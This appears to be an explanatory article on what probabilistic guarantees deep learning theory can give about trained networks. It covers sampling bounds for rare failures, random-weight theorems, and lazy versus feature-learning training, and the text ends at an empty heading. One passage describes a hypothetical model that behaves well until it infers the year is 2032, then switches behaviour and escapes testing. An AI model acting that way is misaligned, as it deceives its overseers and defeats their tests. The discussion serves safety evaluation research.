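# Approximate and probabilistic guarantees about trained neural networks from deep learning theory

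## What a guarantee about a trained network can mean

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of neural networks, the functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that current AI systems run on. Researchers prove theorems and measure how large these numbers are, how strongly they correlate, and how training changes them. But people who deploy a network usually want to know how it will behave, such as how often a chatbot will give dangerous instructions or whether a controller will ever issue an unsafe command. Fully proving that such failures never happen is mostly infeasible. Whether the theory can support something weaker, such as a failure rate with a known error, depends first on what counts as a guarantee, and in particular on what its probabilities are taken over.

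### A network small enough to work by hand

The simplest common design is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants (biases, which theorists often count among the weights), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The usual function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, gives a two-layer example with a single input x and two hidden neurons:

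- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2)
- f(x) = ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂)

The weights here are 1, 1, 2 and −4, and the biases are 0 and −1/2. These are fixed, while the activations h₁ and h₂ change with the input. At x = 1/4, h₁ is 1/4 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1/2. The graph of f is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1/2, falls to 0 at x = 1, and is zero everywhere else. The hidden layer has a width of two neurons, and the network has a depth of two layers. Practical networks are often thousands of neurons wide, and nobody can draw their graphs.

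Training finds the network's weights, starting from random ones (the initialisation). It compares the network's outputs with the correct answers in a set of training data. The loss measures the mismatch as a single number, often the average squared difference. Gradient descent computes how fast the loss would change with each weight, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the correct answer at x = 1/4 is 0.6. The tent network outputs 0.5, so the loss is 0.01. The slope of the loss in the weight 2 is 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) × h₁ = −0.05, so a step size of 0.1 raises that weight to 2.005. The weight −4 doesn't change because h₂ is zero at this input. Real training repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

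### Four kinds of randomness

Chance enters in four places, and "with high probability" has a different meaning in each.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What "with 99% probability" means |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The design of the network | 99 in 100 freshly drawn networks have the property |
| Inputs | One network, with all its weights | That network has the property on 99 in 100 inputs from a stated distribution |
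| Training data | The source of the data and the training method | 99 in 100 datasets that one might have collected lead to a network with the property |
| Training seed | The dataset and the training method | 99 in 100 reruns of the same training end in a network with the property |

The training seed determines the random choices within a run, such as the order of the data and which neurons dropout switches off at each step. The Alignment Research Center's research agenda, *Competing with sampling*, also counts the initial weights as part of the seed. Chatbots also pick their words at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) handles this by treating the extra random bits as part of the input.

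Theorems about random networks usually treat the initial weights as random. Generalisation bounds, which limit average error on new data, treat the training data as a random draw. Someone about to deploy a particular network mostly needs a guarantee about how it behaves across inputs, because its weights are fixed once training has finished.

Experimenters can measure how much the randomness in training affects the result. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) trained pools of 100 models that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, or only in the dropout pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for language models with 300 million weights, from five runs per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied,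 and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a third, but the pattern fits the paper's explanation that a little instability of any kind produces most of the spread.

Networks that differ only slightly in loss can differ more in behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing either the initial weights or the data order did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but it did affect how the models handled unfamiliar kinds. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model and finds training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) identifies one of these runs, seed 3 of the model with 410 million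 weights, as a substantial training failure. The average of the other nine runs at that size would be a poor guide to that network.

### The average over networks and the average over inputs

An average over random inputs, with one network's weights held fixed, describes that particular network. Physicists call this a quenched average. An average over networks, which they call annealed, fixes the input and draws the weights at random, so it does not describe any particular network.

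The tent network shows how much they can differ. Its average output over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/2. We can instead average over networks by keeping the hidden layer, fixing x = 1/2, and drawing the two output weights from a standard Gaussian instead of using 2 and −4. The average output is then about 0.20, and half of the draws give zero, although the tent network itself outputs 1 at that input. The figure of 0.20 is correct, but it describes the population of randomly drawn networks rather than the tent network.

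Much of deep learning theory describes populations of networks rather than individual ones. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) note that the trained weights depend on the initial draw, the learning algorithm and the training data, and they try to calculate the resulting distribution over trained networks. We can still use such a distribution to draw conclusions about an individual network. If the failure probability averages one in a million over networks, at most one network in a thousand can have a failure probability above one in a thousand, since otherwise the average would be higher. Some quantities are also self-averaging, which means they barely differ from one wide network to the next, so the average describes nearly all of them. Both arguments assume that the network in question is a random draw from the population the theorem covers. Many of the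 theorems cover networks with random initial weights, and a trained network is not a random draw from that distribution.

One result can involve both kinds of average. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cumulant propagation to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from its weights. The proof of accuracy bounds the squared error on average over random weights. The squared error for a particular network could be larger than this average, but at most one in a hundred networks can have a squared error more than a hundred times the average.

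### Grades of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that holds for every input. For example, we can prove that the tent network f never outputs more than 1 by checking its value at each bend, because f is a straight line between neighboring bends and zero beyond the outermost ones. Formal verification extends this kind of reasoning to larger networks.

A weaker kind of guarantee holds with a stated probability. Its meaning depends on which of the four sources of randomness the probability refers to, and one guarantee can contain more than one probability. For example, "With 95% confidence, this network fails on fewer than one input in a million" contains two. The one in a million is over the inputs that the network will receive, and the 95% is over the random draw of test inputs.

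An estimate can sometimes have a proved margin of error. The slope of the tent is never steeper than 2, so the average of f over the midpoints of 1,000 equal intervals is certain to be within 0.0005 of f's mean between 0 and 1. This method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. For a network with 1,000 inputs, a grid with only two points along each axis already has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points.

The remaining estimates have no proven error bound and rest on an assumption that seems reasonable. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) includes a simple one as a baseline. The method records how far a given word's score falls below the model's highest score on many inputs, fits a Gaussian to those gaps, and uses it to estimate the probability that the word becomes the top choice. In a later talk, Hilton said that the team's attempts to model these scores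 as Gaussian had missed the tails, which are what matter for rare events.

An estimate of this kind can still earn trust through a track record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from 900 queries to the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. No theorem guarantees that the next forecast will be as accurate. But a stronger grade of guarantee is not always more useful, since a rough estimate of a failure rate that people worry about can matter more than a proof of a property that hardly matters.

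### What sampling gives

Plain testing is the baseline for any cleverer method. It runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of a single output divided by N, however large or complicated the network. According to Wu and colleagues, when outputs have a variance around 1, a typical error of ε takes 1/ε² runs. The tent network's output has a variance of 1/12 when x is uniform between 0 and 1, so 100 runs give a typical error of 0.029. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many runs, so a typical error of 0.0029 takes 10,000.

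A failure probability is also an average of a quantity that equals 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise. If an output above 0.9 counts as a failure, the tent network fails for x between 0.45 and 0.55, which has probability 0.1. An estimate from 10,000 runs is within about 3% of that value. In general, the relative error for a small failure probability p is about 1/√(pN), where N is the number of runs. When p is one in a million, the error after a million runs is about as large as p, and reducing it to 10% of p takes about a hundred million runs.

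Often a test finds no failures, and this also gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If that probability is p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small clinical trials. For large N, the limit is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three million runs without a failure therefore put the failure probability below about one in a million, at 95% confidence.

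In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests of chatbots. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes by giving no harmful answers, the rule bounds its harm rate on such prompts at 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass only 0.5% of the time, but one with a harm rate of one in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time.

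The arithmetic also assumes that the prompts are independent, but real test sets contain groups of near-paraphrases. If each group had 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within it, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones under Kaur's correction.

### Where sampling runs out

A test of N runs with no failures can hardly distinguish between failure probabilities far below 1/N. Three million runs would all pass with probability 99.7% if the failure probability were one in a billion, and with probability 99.9997% if it were one in a trillion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It is feasible as a one-off for very small models. Wu and Hilton ran language models of one, two and four layers on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each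 input distribution, to get true values in that range for checking their estimates.

More test runs do not protect against a change in the input distribution. The tent network never fails on inputs between 0 and 0.4, so no number of tests there would reveal that it fails on every input strictly between 0.45 and 0.55. Kaur points out that, more generally, the failures may lie in a region where test inputs almost never fall and deployment inputs almost always do. A test with no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, unless something relates the two distributions.

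One such tie would be an assurance that no input is more than R times likelier in deployment than in testing. The failure probability could then grow at most R-fold, so with R = 1,000, a bound of one in a million would become one in a thousand. It is hard to see who could give that assurance for a public chatbot. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

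Deployment also exposes rare failures because models handle so many queries. Jones and colleagues note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of one in a million means about a thousand failures daily. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the example of a million queries a day at the same failure probability, which gives one expected failure a day and a 63% chance of at least one (their footnote conflates the two figures).

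They also measured how much testing one reply per question can miss. On 313 harmful questions, the safety-trained model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% when it always chose its most likely next word. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful reply.

Hilton gives an example of how a change in inputs can make a rare failure common. A hypothetical model works out the current year from whatever it reads, acts exactly as its developers want until the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers can try to fake the date, but changing it on a stack of news articles leaves inconsistencies that a capable model may detect. The failure might therefore never appear in testing, but it would appear on ordinary inputs once 2032 began. Hilton hopes that a method that examines the model's internals could find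 the mechanism that switches its behavior, without anyone having to construct an input that triggers it.

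## Theorems about networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers, which makes them the easiest weights to analyze. Working layer by layer, theorists can calculate how large the activations will be, how similar the outputs for two inputs will be, and how much both vary from one draw of the weights to the next.

### How activation size passes from layer to layer

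In an MLP with n neurons in every layer, a neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of the n activations in the layer below, before the nonlinear function is applied. If the biases are zero and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance v, then for a fixed input the terms of this sum are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The pre-activation's variance is therefore n × v × the mean squared activation in the layer below.

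ReLU halves the mean square of the pre-activations, because they are equally likely to be positive or negative and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If the pre-activations in one layer have variance q, the activations have mean square q/2, and the next layer's pre-activations have variance n × v × q/2, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and v is the variance of the weights. This equals q exactly when v = 2/n, a rule engineers call He initialization, after Kaiming He. Over 30 layers, the variance would shrink by a factor of about a billion with v = 1/n, which halves it at every layer, and grow about 190,000-fold with v = 3/n.

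For a general nonlinear function φ, weights of variance σ_w²/n and biases of variance σ_b², the variance in a very wide network follows the recursion

q(next layer) = σ_b² + σ_w² × E[φ(z)²],

where z is Gaussian with variance q and E denotes an average. Hanin uses this recursion to choose σ_w² and σ_b² so that sizes neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth.

### How similar two inputs remain

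The same argument works for two inputs that pass through the same network. Their covariance in the next layer is σ_b² + σ_w² × E[φ(z)φ(z′)], where z and z′ are Gaussians with the current covariance. For ReLU with weight variance 2/n and two inputs of equal length, this average has a closed form, and the correlation ρ changes at each layer to

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π.

If two inputs are unrelated, ρ = 0 and z and z′ are independent. With unit variance, each has an average of 1/√(2π) after ReLU, so their product averages 1/(2π). Multiplying by σ_w² = 2 gives a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.318, after one layer. The correlation is positive because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.494 after two layers, 0.605 after three, 0.681 after four and about 0.97 after 32. According to Hanin, the correlation's distance from 1 shrinks in proportion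 to 1/L², where L is the depth. A very deep and very wide random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length.

This doesn't happen with every nonlinear function. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write the correlation map as a power series in ρ with nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1. The constant term is the square of φ's average over a standard Gaussian, divided by the average of φ². If φ has zero average, the constant term vanishes and uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated. They show that the correlation of any two inputs then shrinks to zero exponentially fast with depth, unless the inputs are multiples of each other.

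Tanh, a smooth function that maps every number to between −1 and 1, has this property, and so does ReLU with 1/√(2π) subtracted from its output. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.426 after one layer and 0.356 after two, and once it is small, each further layer multiplies it by about 0.73. Subtracting this constant therefore makes a deep random network's outputs for different inputs nearly uncorrelated instead of nearly alike.

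### The ordered and chaotic phases

For a tanh network, the designer can choose both σ_w² and σ_b². Consider two inputs that lie close together. In a very wide network, each layer multiplies their squared distance by

χ = σ_w² × E[φ′(z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is 0.9, the squared distance falls to 0.5% of its original value over 50 layers, and the network has nearly lost the difference between the inputs. If χ is 1.1, a tiny squared distance grows about 117-fold, so nearby inputs end up far apart. Physicists call the two cases the ordered phase and the chaotic phase, and the line χ = 1 between them is the edge of chaos. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, began this line of analysis.

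In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues connected the phases to training. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss with respect to weights in early layers, which is computed backward through the same layers. They showed that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Each phase also has a characteristic depth beyond which information about the input is lost, and they found that networks train only if they are not much deeper than that. At χ = 0.9, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of e about every 9.5 layers. On the edge of chaos, the characteristic depth is infinite. Dropout removes this critical point, which limits how deep a trainable network can be.

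Even at the edge of chaos, the correlation between two inputs approaches 1 for a smooth function such as tanh, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/L. Pairs of inputs that started with different similarities therefore end up with nearly the same one. Hanin describes a remedy that makes the nonlinear function closer to a straight line as the network gets wider, for example by replacing tanh(t) with √n × tanh(t/√n). Each layer is then only slightly nonlinear, and the total effect depends on the ratio of depth to width.

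### Why very wide random networks are Gaussian processes

So far the recursions have treated pre-activations as Gaussian. Once we know the activations in one layer, a pre-activation in the next is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by known numbers, which is exactly Gaussian at any width n. Its variance depends on the average of the n squared activations, and the covariance between two inputs' pre-activations depends on the average of the n products of their activations. As n grows, these averages converge to fixed values, so the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and if its mean is zero, its covariances determine it completely.

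Neal discovered this for networks with one hidden layer in 1995, according to Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019). *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Hron and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deep networks. A reader commenting on the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* points out that Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, while Matthews and colleagues widened them all together, which is harder to analyze and closer to how people build networks.

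Hanin's version of the theorem assumes a fixed depth, fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, and a nonlinear function that grows no faster than a polynomial. The weights must be independent with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n. They need not be Gaussian, as long as extreme values are rare.

The theorem implies that if the outputs are scaled to have variance 1 over draws of the weights, about one in 740 networks has an output above 3 at any fixed input. With 32 ReLU layers, the outputs for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.97, so they have the same sign in about 93% of networks.

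### Corrections at finite width

In a network of finite width, the layer averages still vary from draw to draw. For a fixed input and random weights, two neurons in the same layer are uncorrelated, because their weights have independent random signs, but they are not independent. Both add up the same activations, so when a draw makes those activations large, both neurons tend to be far from zero. Hanin's recursion gives the covariance of their squares, which is proportional to L/n when the initialization keeps sizes stable.

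If the weights are instead fixed and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the covariance of two neurons in the first layer is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights. With weight variance 2/n, this sum has n terms of random sign, so its typical size is 2/√n. Each neuron has a variance of about 2, so their correlation is around 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256. Wu and colleagues give 1/√n as the typical order of the covariances throughout the network.

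These covariances average to zero over networks because their signs are random, but they matter a great deal for a given network. In the correlation matrix of 256 first-layer neurons, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to about 255, nearly as much as those of the diagonal entries, which add up to 256. Correlations between neurons also matter to Roberts and Yaida because training amplifies them as the network learns useful representations, and the infinite-width limit removes them.

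Finite width also makes each neuron's distribution over draws slightly non-Gaussian. For ReLU, we can calculate this exactly. Given the layer below, a neuron is Gaussian with some variance V. Each hidden layer multiplies V by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. If V starts at 1, the average of V² after L layers is (1 + 5/n)ᴸ, and the neuron's average fourth power is three times that. A Gaussian with variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3, so the excess is

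3[(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1],

which is the fourth cumulant that Nica and Ortmann (2026) state in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*. For small L/n it is about 15L/n, so depth over width governs the departure from the Gaussian.

For a width of 256, the formulas give the following values. The last row is calculated with V as log-normal, which Nica and Ortmann describe as its limiting distribution when depth and width grow in proportion.

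| | Infinite width | L = 4, n = 256 | L = 32, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth over width | 0 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Average fourth power of an output with variance 1 | 3 | 3.24 | 5.57 |
| Standard deviation of V across draws (the mean is 1) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Share of draws with an output above 3 | 0.13% | 0.21% | about 0.6% |

At four layers, the Gaussian describes ordinary outputs well but misses more than a third of the large ones. At 32 layers it misses more than three quarters. The approximation 15L/n is also becoming inaccurate at that depth, giving an excess of 1.88 when the correct value is 2.57. Adding more terms in 1/n helps while L/n is small, but Nica and Ortmann note that all the terms become equally important once L/n is around 1.

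They also prove how fast the error shrinks at a fixed depth, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is of order 1/n for the Gaussian and of order 1/n² for their corrected distribution, which multiplies the Gaussian density by a polynomial based on the fourth cumulant. The result covers every event, including rare ones, but it gives only the order of the error, not the constant, so it provides no margin of error at a width of 256. Even a total variation error of 0.01 would be more than seven times the probability of 0.13% in the table.

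### Theorems about transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, process a sequence of tokens (pieces of text). Their attention layers compute scores that determine how much each token draws on the others, and several attention heads do this in parallel. Hanin writes that the Gaussian process limit holds for virtually any feed-forward design. For attention, the limit comes with the condition that the number of heads goes to infinity, which real models do not meet. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026), for example, proves the limit under this condition for four kinds of graph transformer.

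*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) proves that, with a realistic, finite number of heads, the layer's output converges to a hierarchical Gaussian distribution rather than a Gaussian one. This means that the output is Gaussian given the attention scores, but the scores themselves remain random however wide the layer is. In a multilayer perceptron, greater width averages this kind of randomness away.

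Other work tracks how similar tokens are to each other from layer to layer, much as the correlation map does for inputs. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) describes rank collapse, in which the representations of different tokens converge to a low-dimensional subspace, as a central obstacle in deep transformers. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) covers complete transformers, with attention, MLP layers, normalization and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). For very long sequences, it finds a sharp transition between two kinds of attention. In one, each token attends almost equally to all the others, which causes rank collapse. In the other, attention concentrates on very few tokens, which the paper calls entropy collapse. The theory also predicts a trainable region with small initial weights and strong skip connections. The researchers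 tested this by training 60-layer BERT language models from two initializations in each region, and the models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train.

This useful prediction about real training runs comes from random weights alone, but it concerns only whether a model will learn at all, not what it will do afterward.

### When a statement about draws applies to one network

All of these theorems assume that the inputs are fixed before the weights are drawn. The order matters because only one in 740 very wide networks has an output above 3 at an input chosen in advance, but someone who already has the network can search for an input that produces such an output.

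A statement of this form applies to a single network when nearly all draws give similar values. Hanin proves that they do for averages over the neurons in a layer, such as the mean squared activation at a given input. The variance of such an average across draws is at most a constant divided by n, and higher moments shrink faster, so large deviations are even rarer. The constant depends on the depth, the inputs and the nonlinear function. The table gives examples for ReLU. At a width of 256 and a depth of four, most networks are within about 30% of the calculated size. Reducing the standard deviation to 1% at that depth would require a width of about 200,000. At a width of 256 and a depth of 32, the calculated size is a poor estimate for any one network.

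The output of a random network does not converge to a fixed value as width grows. At a fixed input, its variance over draws of the weights stays at 1 at any width, because the output is a single neuron and not an average over many. The correlation map shows that a ReLU network's average output over inputs also keeps varying between draws. In a very wide network with four hidden layers, the outputs at two random high-dimensional inputs, which are nearly always unrelated, have a correlation of 0.681 across draws. So 0.681 of the variance comes from an offset common to all of a network's inputs, and the remaining 0.319 comes from differences between inputs.

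This has a large effect on failure probabilities. If an output above 3 counts as a failure, the failure probability averaged over networks is one in 740. But a network with an offset of zero, the median, fails on only about one input in 18 million. About one network in 130 has an offset of 2 or more, and at an offset of exactly 2 the failure probability is 3.8%. The few networks with large offsets account for nearly all of the average. The figure of one in 740 therefore overstates the failure probability of a typical network by a factor of about 25,000 and is far too low for a network with a large offset.

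An activation function with zero average, such as the shifted ReLU, removes the shared offset in the infinite-width limit, because outputs at unrelated inputs are then independent across random draws of the weights. The average failure rate over networks, about one input in 740, is then also the failure rate of nearly every individual network. Dunbar and Aaronson show that depth also helps, because it brings the outputs at even related inputs closer to independence. But they estimate that for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth to keep the finite-width corrections small, and their calculation assumes that terms of order 1/n² behave reasonably.

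An average over random networks can be misleading about whether a signal grows or shrinks in most of them. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives an example in which each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over networks stays constant with depth, but in most deep networks the distance shrinks, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average doesn't fall because the distance grows in the few networks where most of the factors are 1.1.

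Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk through the layers and calculates its average step. In a typical network on the standard edge of chaos, distances shrink slightly at every layer. Preserving them requires increasing σ_w² by about 7.9/n for tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, where n is the width. At a width of 64 this gives 0.12, and simulations give 0.14. The critical point for the average over networks moves in the opposite direction. Caesar argues that this explains why earlier calculations of averages found no shift but simulations found one.

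The difference matters for training because gradients follow the same random walk. At a width of 64, after passing back through 96 layers, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its starting value on the standard edge of chaos and to 83% on the corrected edge. Caesar's result also applies in part to many pairs of inputs in one network. Averaged over the pairs, the logarithm of the squared distance changes at the calculated rate, apart from an offset specific to that network. This offset accounts for about two fifths of the variance of the walk, and testing more inputs doesn't remove it.

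Some theorems don't require the inputs to be chosen in advance. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) concerns the slopes of random tanh networks across a whole cube of inputs. With a bound of this kind, for nearly every draw of the weights, the network's slopes stay below the limit everywhere in the cube, even at inputs picked after seeing the weights. The margin of error for the tent network's average also came from a slope limit, although that grid method remains impractical for networks with many inputs.

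## Theorems and measurements of how training changes the weights

The theorems about random networks assume that the weights are independent of the inputs. Training ends this independence because gradient descent computes each weight update from the training data. How much of the earlier theory still applies depends on how far the weights move, which depends on a scaling factor the designer chooses.

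### When every weight barely moves

Consider a two-layer network with n hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ·x is neuron i's weighted sum of the inputs. All the weights start as independent standard Gaussians, and the inputs have length 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at an ordinary size whatever the width. It also makes the slope of the output in any single weight about 1/√n. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so over a fixed training time each weight moves by about 1/√n. At a width of 10,000, a weight of typical size 1 changes by about 0.01.

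The output can still change a lot. Each neuron changes it by about 1/n, the product of a slope and a weight movement, and gradient descent moves the weights so that the n changes add up instead of canceling. The correction for curvature is much smaller, at most about 1/√n across all n neurons, because second derivatives within a neuron are about 1/√n and squared movements are about 1/n. A very wide network therefore acts as a linear function of its weights, though not of its inputs, and theorists call this lazy training.

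When such a network trains on an input x′, its output at x changes at a rate proportional to the error at x′ times K(x, x′). K, the neural tangent kernel, is the sum over all weights of the output's slope with respect to that weight at x times the same slope at x′. Here K is an average over n neurons, so it hardly varies between random initializations, and it stays nearly fixed during training because the weights hardly move. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot and colleagues, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved a theorem about it. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the theorem says that a deep network's kernel converges to a fixed limit as the layers widen, over any bounded training time.

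A fixed kernel lets us write down the trained output. With one training example x₁, a target y and the squared loss, training to convergence gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] × (y − f₀(x₁)),

where f₀ is the output before training. If x and x₁ are 60 degrees apart, the ratio of kernels at infinite width is 0.471. A network that starts with outputs of 0.3 at x and −0.2 at x₁, and learns the target 1, will end with an output of 0.3 + 0.471 × 1.2 = 0.865 at x. This is a prediction about one network on an input that it never trained on. Over random draws of the initial weights, the trained output at x is Gaussian with mean 0.47 and standard deviation 0.57.

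Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) give the formula for any number of training examples and any moment in training in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They prove that a network of large enough width n stays within order 1/√n of its linear version if the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) is below a threshold. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights was proportional to 1/√n in the first and last layers and to 1/n in the middle layers. The kernel's change scaled more like 1/n than like the theoretical upper bound of 1/√n.

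Like the finite-width corrections for random networks, the theorem gives the order of the error but no constant, which limits its use as a guarantee. The formula also requires inverting a matrix with at least one row per training example, so a million examples require a matrix with at least 10¹² entries.

### Weak correlations between derivatives

Gradient descent moves the weights along the vector of slopes, and the network stays linear if this movement leaves the slopes nearly unchanged. Shem-Ur and Oz (2024) express this as a condition on correlations in *Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems*. In the simplest case, we multiply the second derivative for each pair of weights by the two weights' slopes and add up the products. A large total means that the vector of slopes points in a direction where the function curves.

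In the two-layer network, only pairs of weights within the same neuron have a nonzero second derivative. The sum over neurons therefore has n terms, each of size (1/√n)³, and is at most about 1/√n. Shem-Ur and Oz prove that such correlations, including those with higher derivatives, vanish as the network grows if and only if training approaches the linear model, and that both happen at matching rates. For wide networks, the rate is 1/√n.

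The proof covers training on one random example at a time, for any fixed number of steps, with a small enough learning rate. In its basic form, it assumes the output is an analytic function of the weights, which rules out ReLU. Because the correlations are taken at the initial weights, one could in principle use them to predict before training whether a network will train lazily.

Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that almost any model, not only a wide network, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the loss falls although the weights hardly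 move, but with a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target neurons.

Practical networks mostly resemble the second case. A lazy network's hidden activations hardly change, so it cannot learn new features, and Simon and colleagues note that linear models of this kind often need more data than real networks do. But they cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained language model through further training, is close to linear. The kernel formula may therefore describe the changes from fine-tuning better than it describes the original training.

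### When the features move

If the two-layer network uses a factor of 1/n instead of 1/√n, each slope is about 1/n, and the learning rate must grow in proportion to n for the output to change at a speed that doesn't depend on n. Each weight then moves by about n × 1/n = 1, as large as its initial value. The curvature terms also add up to about 1, so the linear approximation fails and the neurons' weight vectors can turn toward useful directions in the data.

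According to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, several groups worked out a mean-field limit for infinitely wide networks around 2018. In this limit, each neuron responds only to the average effect of all the others. The groups described the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, which evolves deterministically.

Its advantage for guarantees is that the output is an average over neurons, so with the data, the input and the training time fixed, nearly all draws of the initial weights lead to the same trained output. The lazy network in the example, by contrast, kept a standard deviation of 0.57. The disadvantage is that the distribution follows a flow equation with no general closed-form solution, so predicting an output usually requires solving it numerically.

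For some years, the mean-field theory of training covered only two-layer networks. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a series of papers on how the distributions of activations and gradients change through training, extended it to deep networks. A central result, summarized by Simon and colleagues, is that every way of scaling with width that neither diverges nor becomes trivial leads either to the lazy limit or to a limit in which features evolve. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the scaling that gives feature learning in every layer.

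*Tensor Programs V* (2022) lists the rules, given below up to constants for an MLP with n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs. Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, is a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step.

| | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, standard | 1/d | 1/n | 1/n |
| Initial variance, μP | 1/d | 1/n | 1/n² |
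| Learning rate for gradient descent, μP | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Learning rate for Adam, μP | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

Standard practice uses one learning rate for all layers. *Tensor Programs V* shows that this makes the output of a linear network f(x) = Σ vᵢuᵢx grow with its width n after one training step. The weights uᵢ have size 1 and the weights vᵢ have size 1/√n. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the error. This adds the term θ × Σuᵢ² × x to the output, which is about θnx. If n is 10,000, θ is 0.1 and x is 1, the output jumps to about 1,000. Under μP, the output layer's learning rate is 1/n, so this term is about θx.

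### How large each layer's update must be

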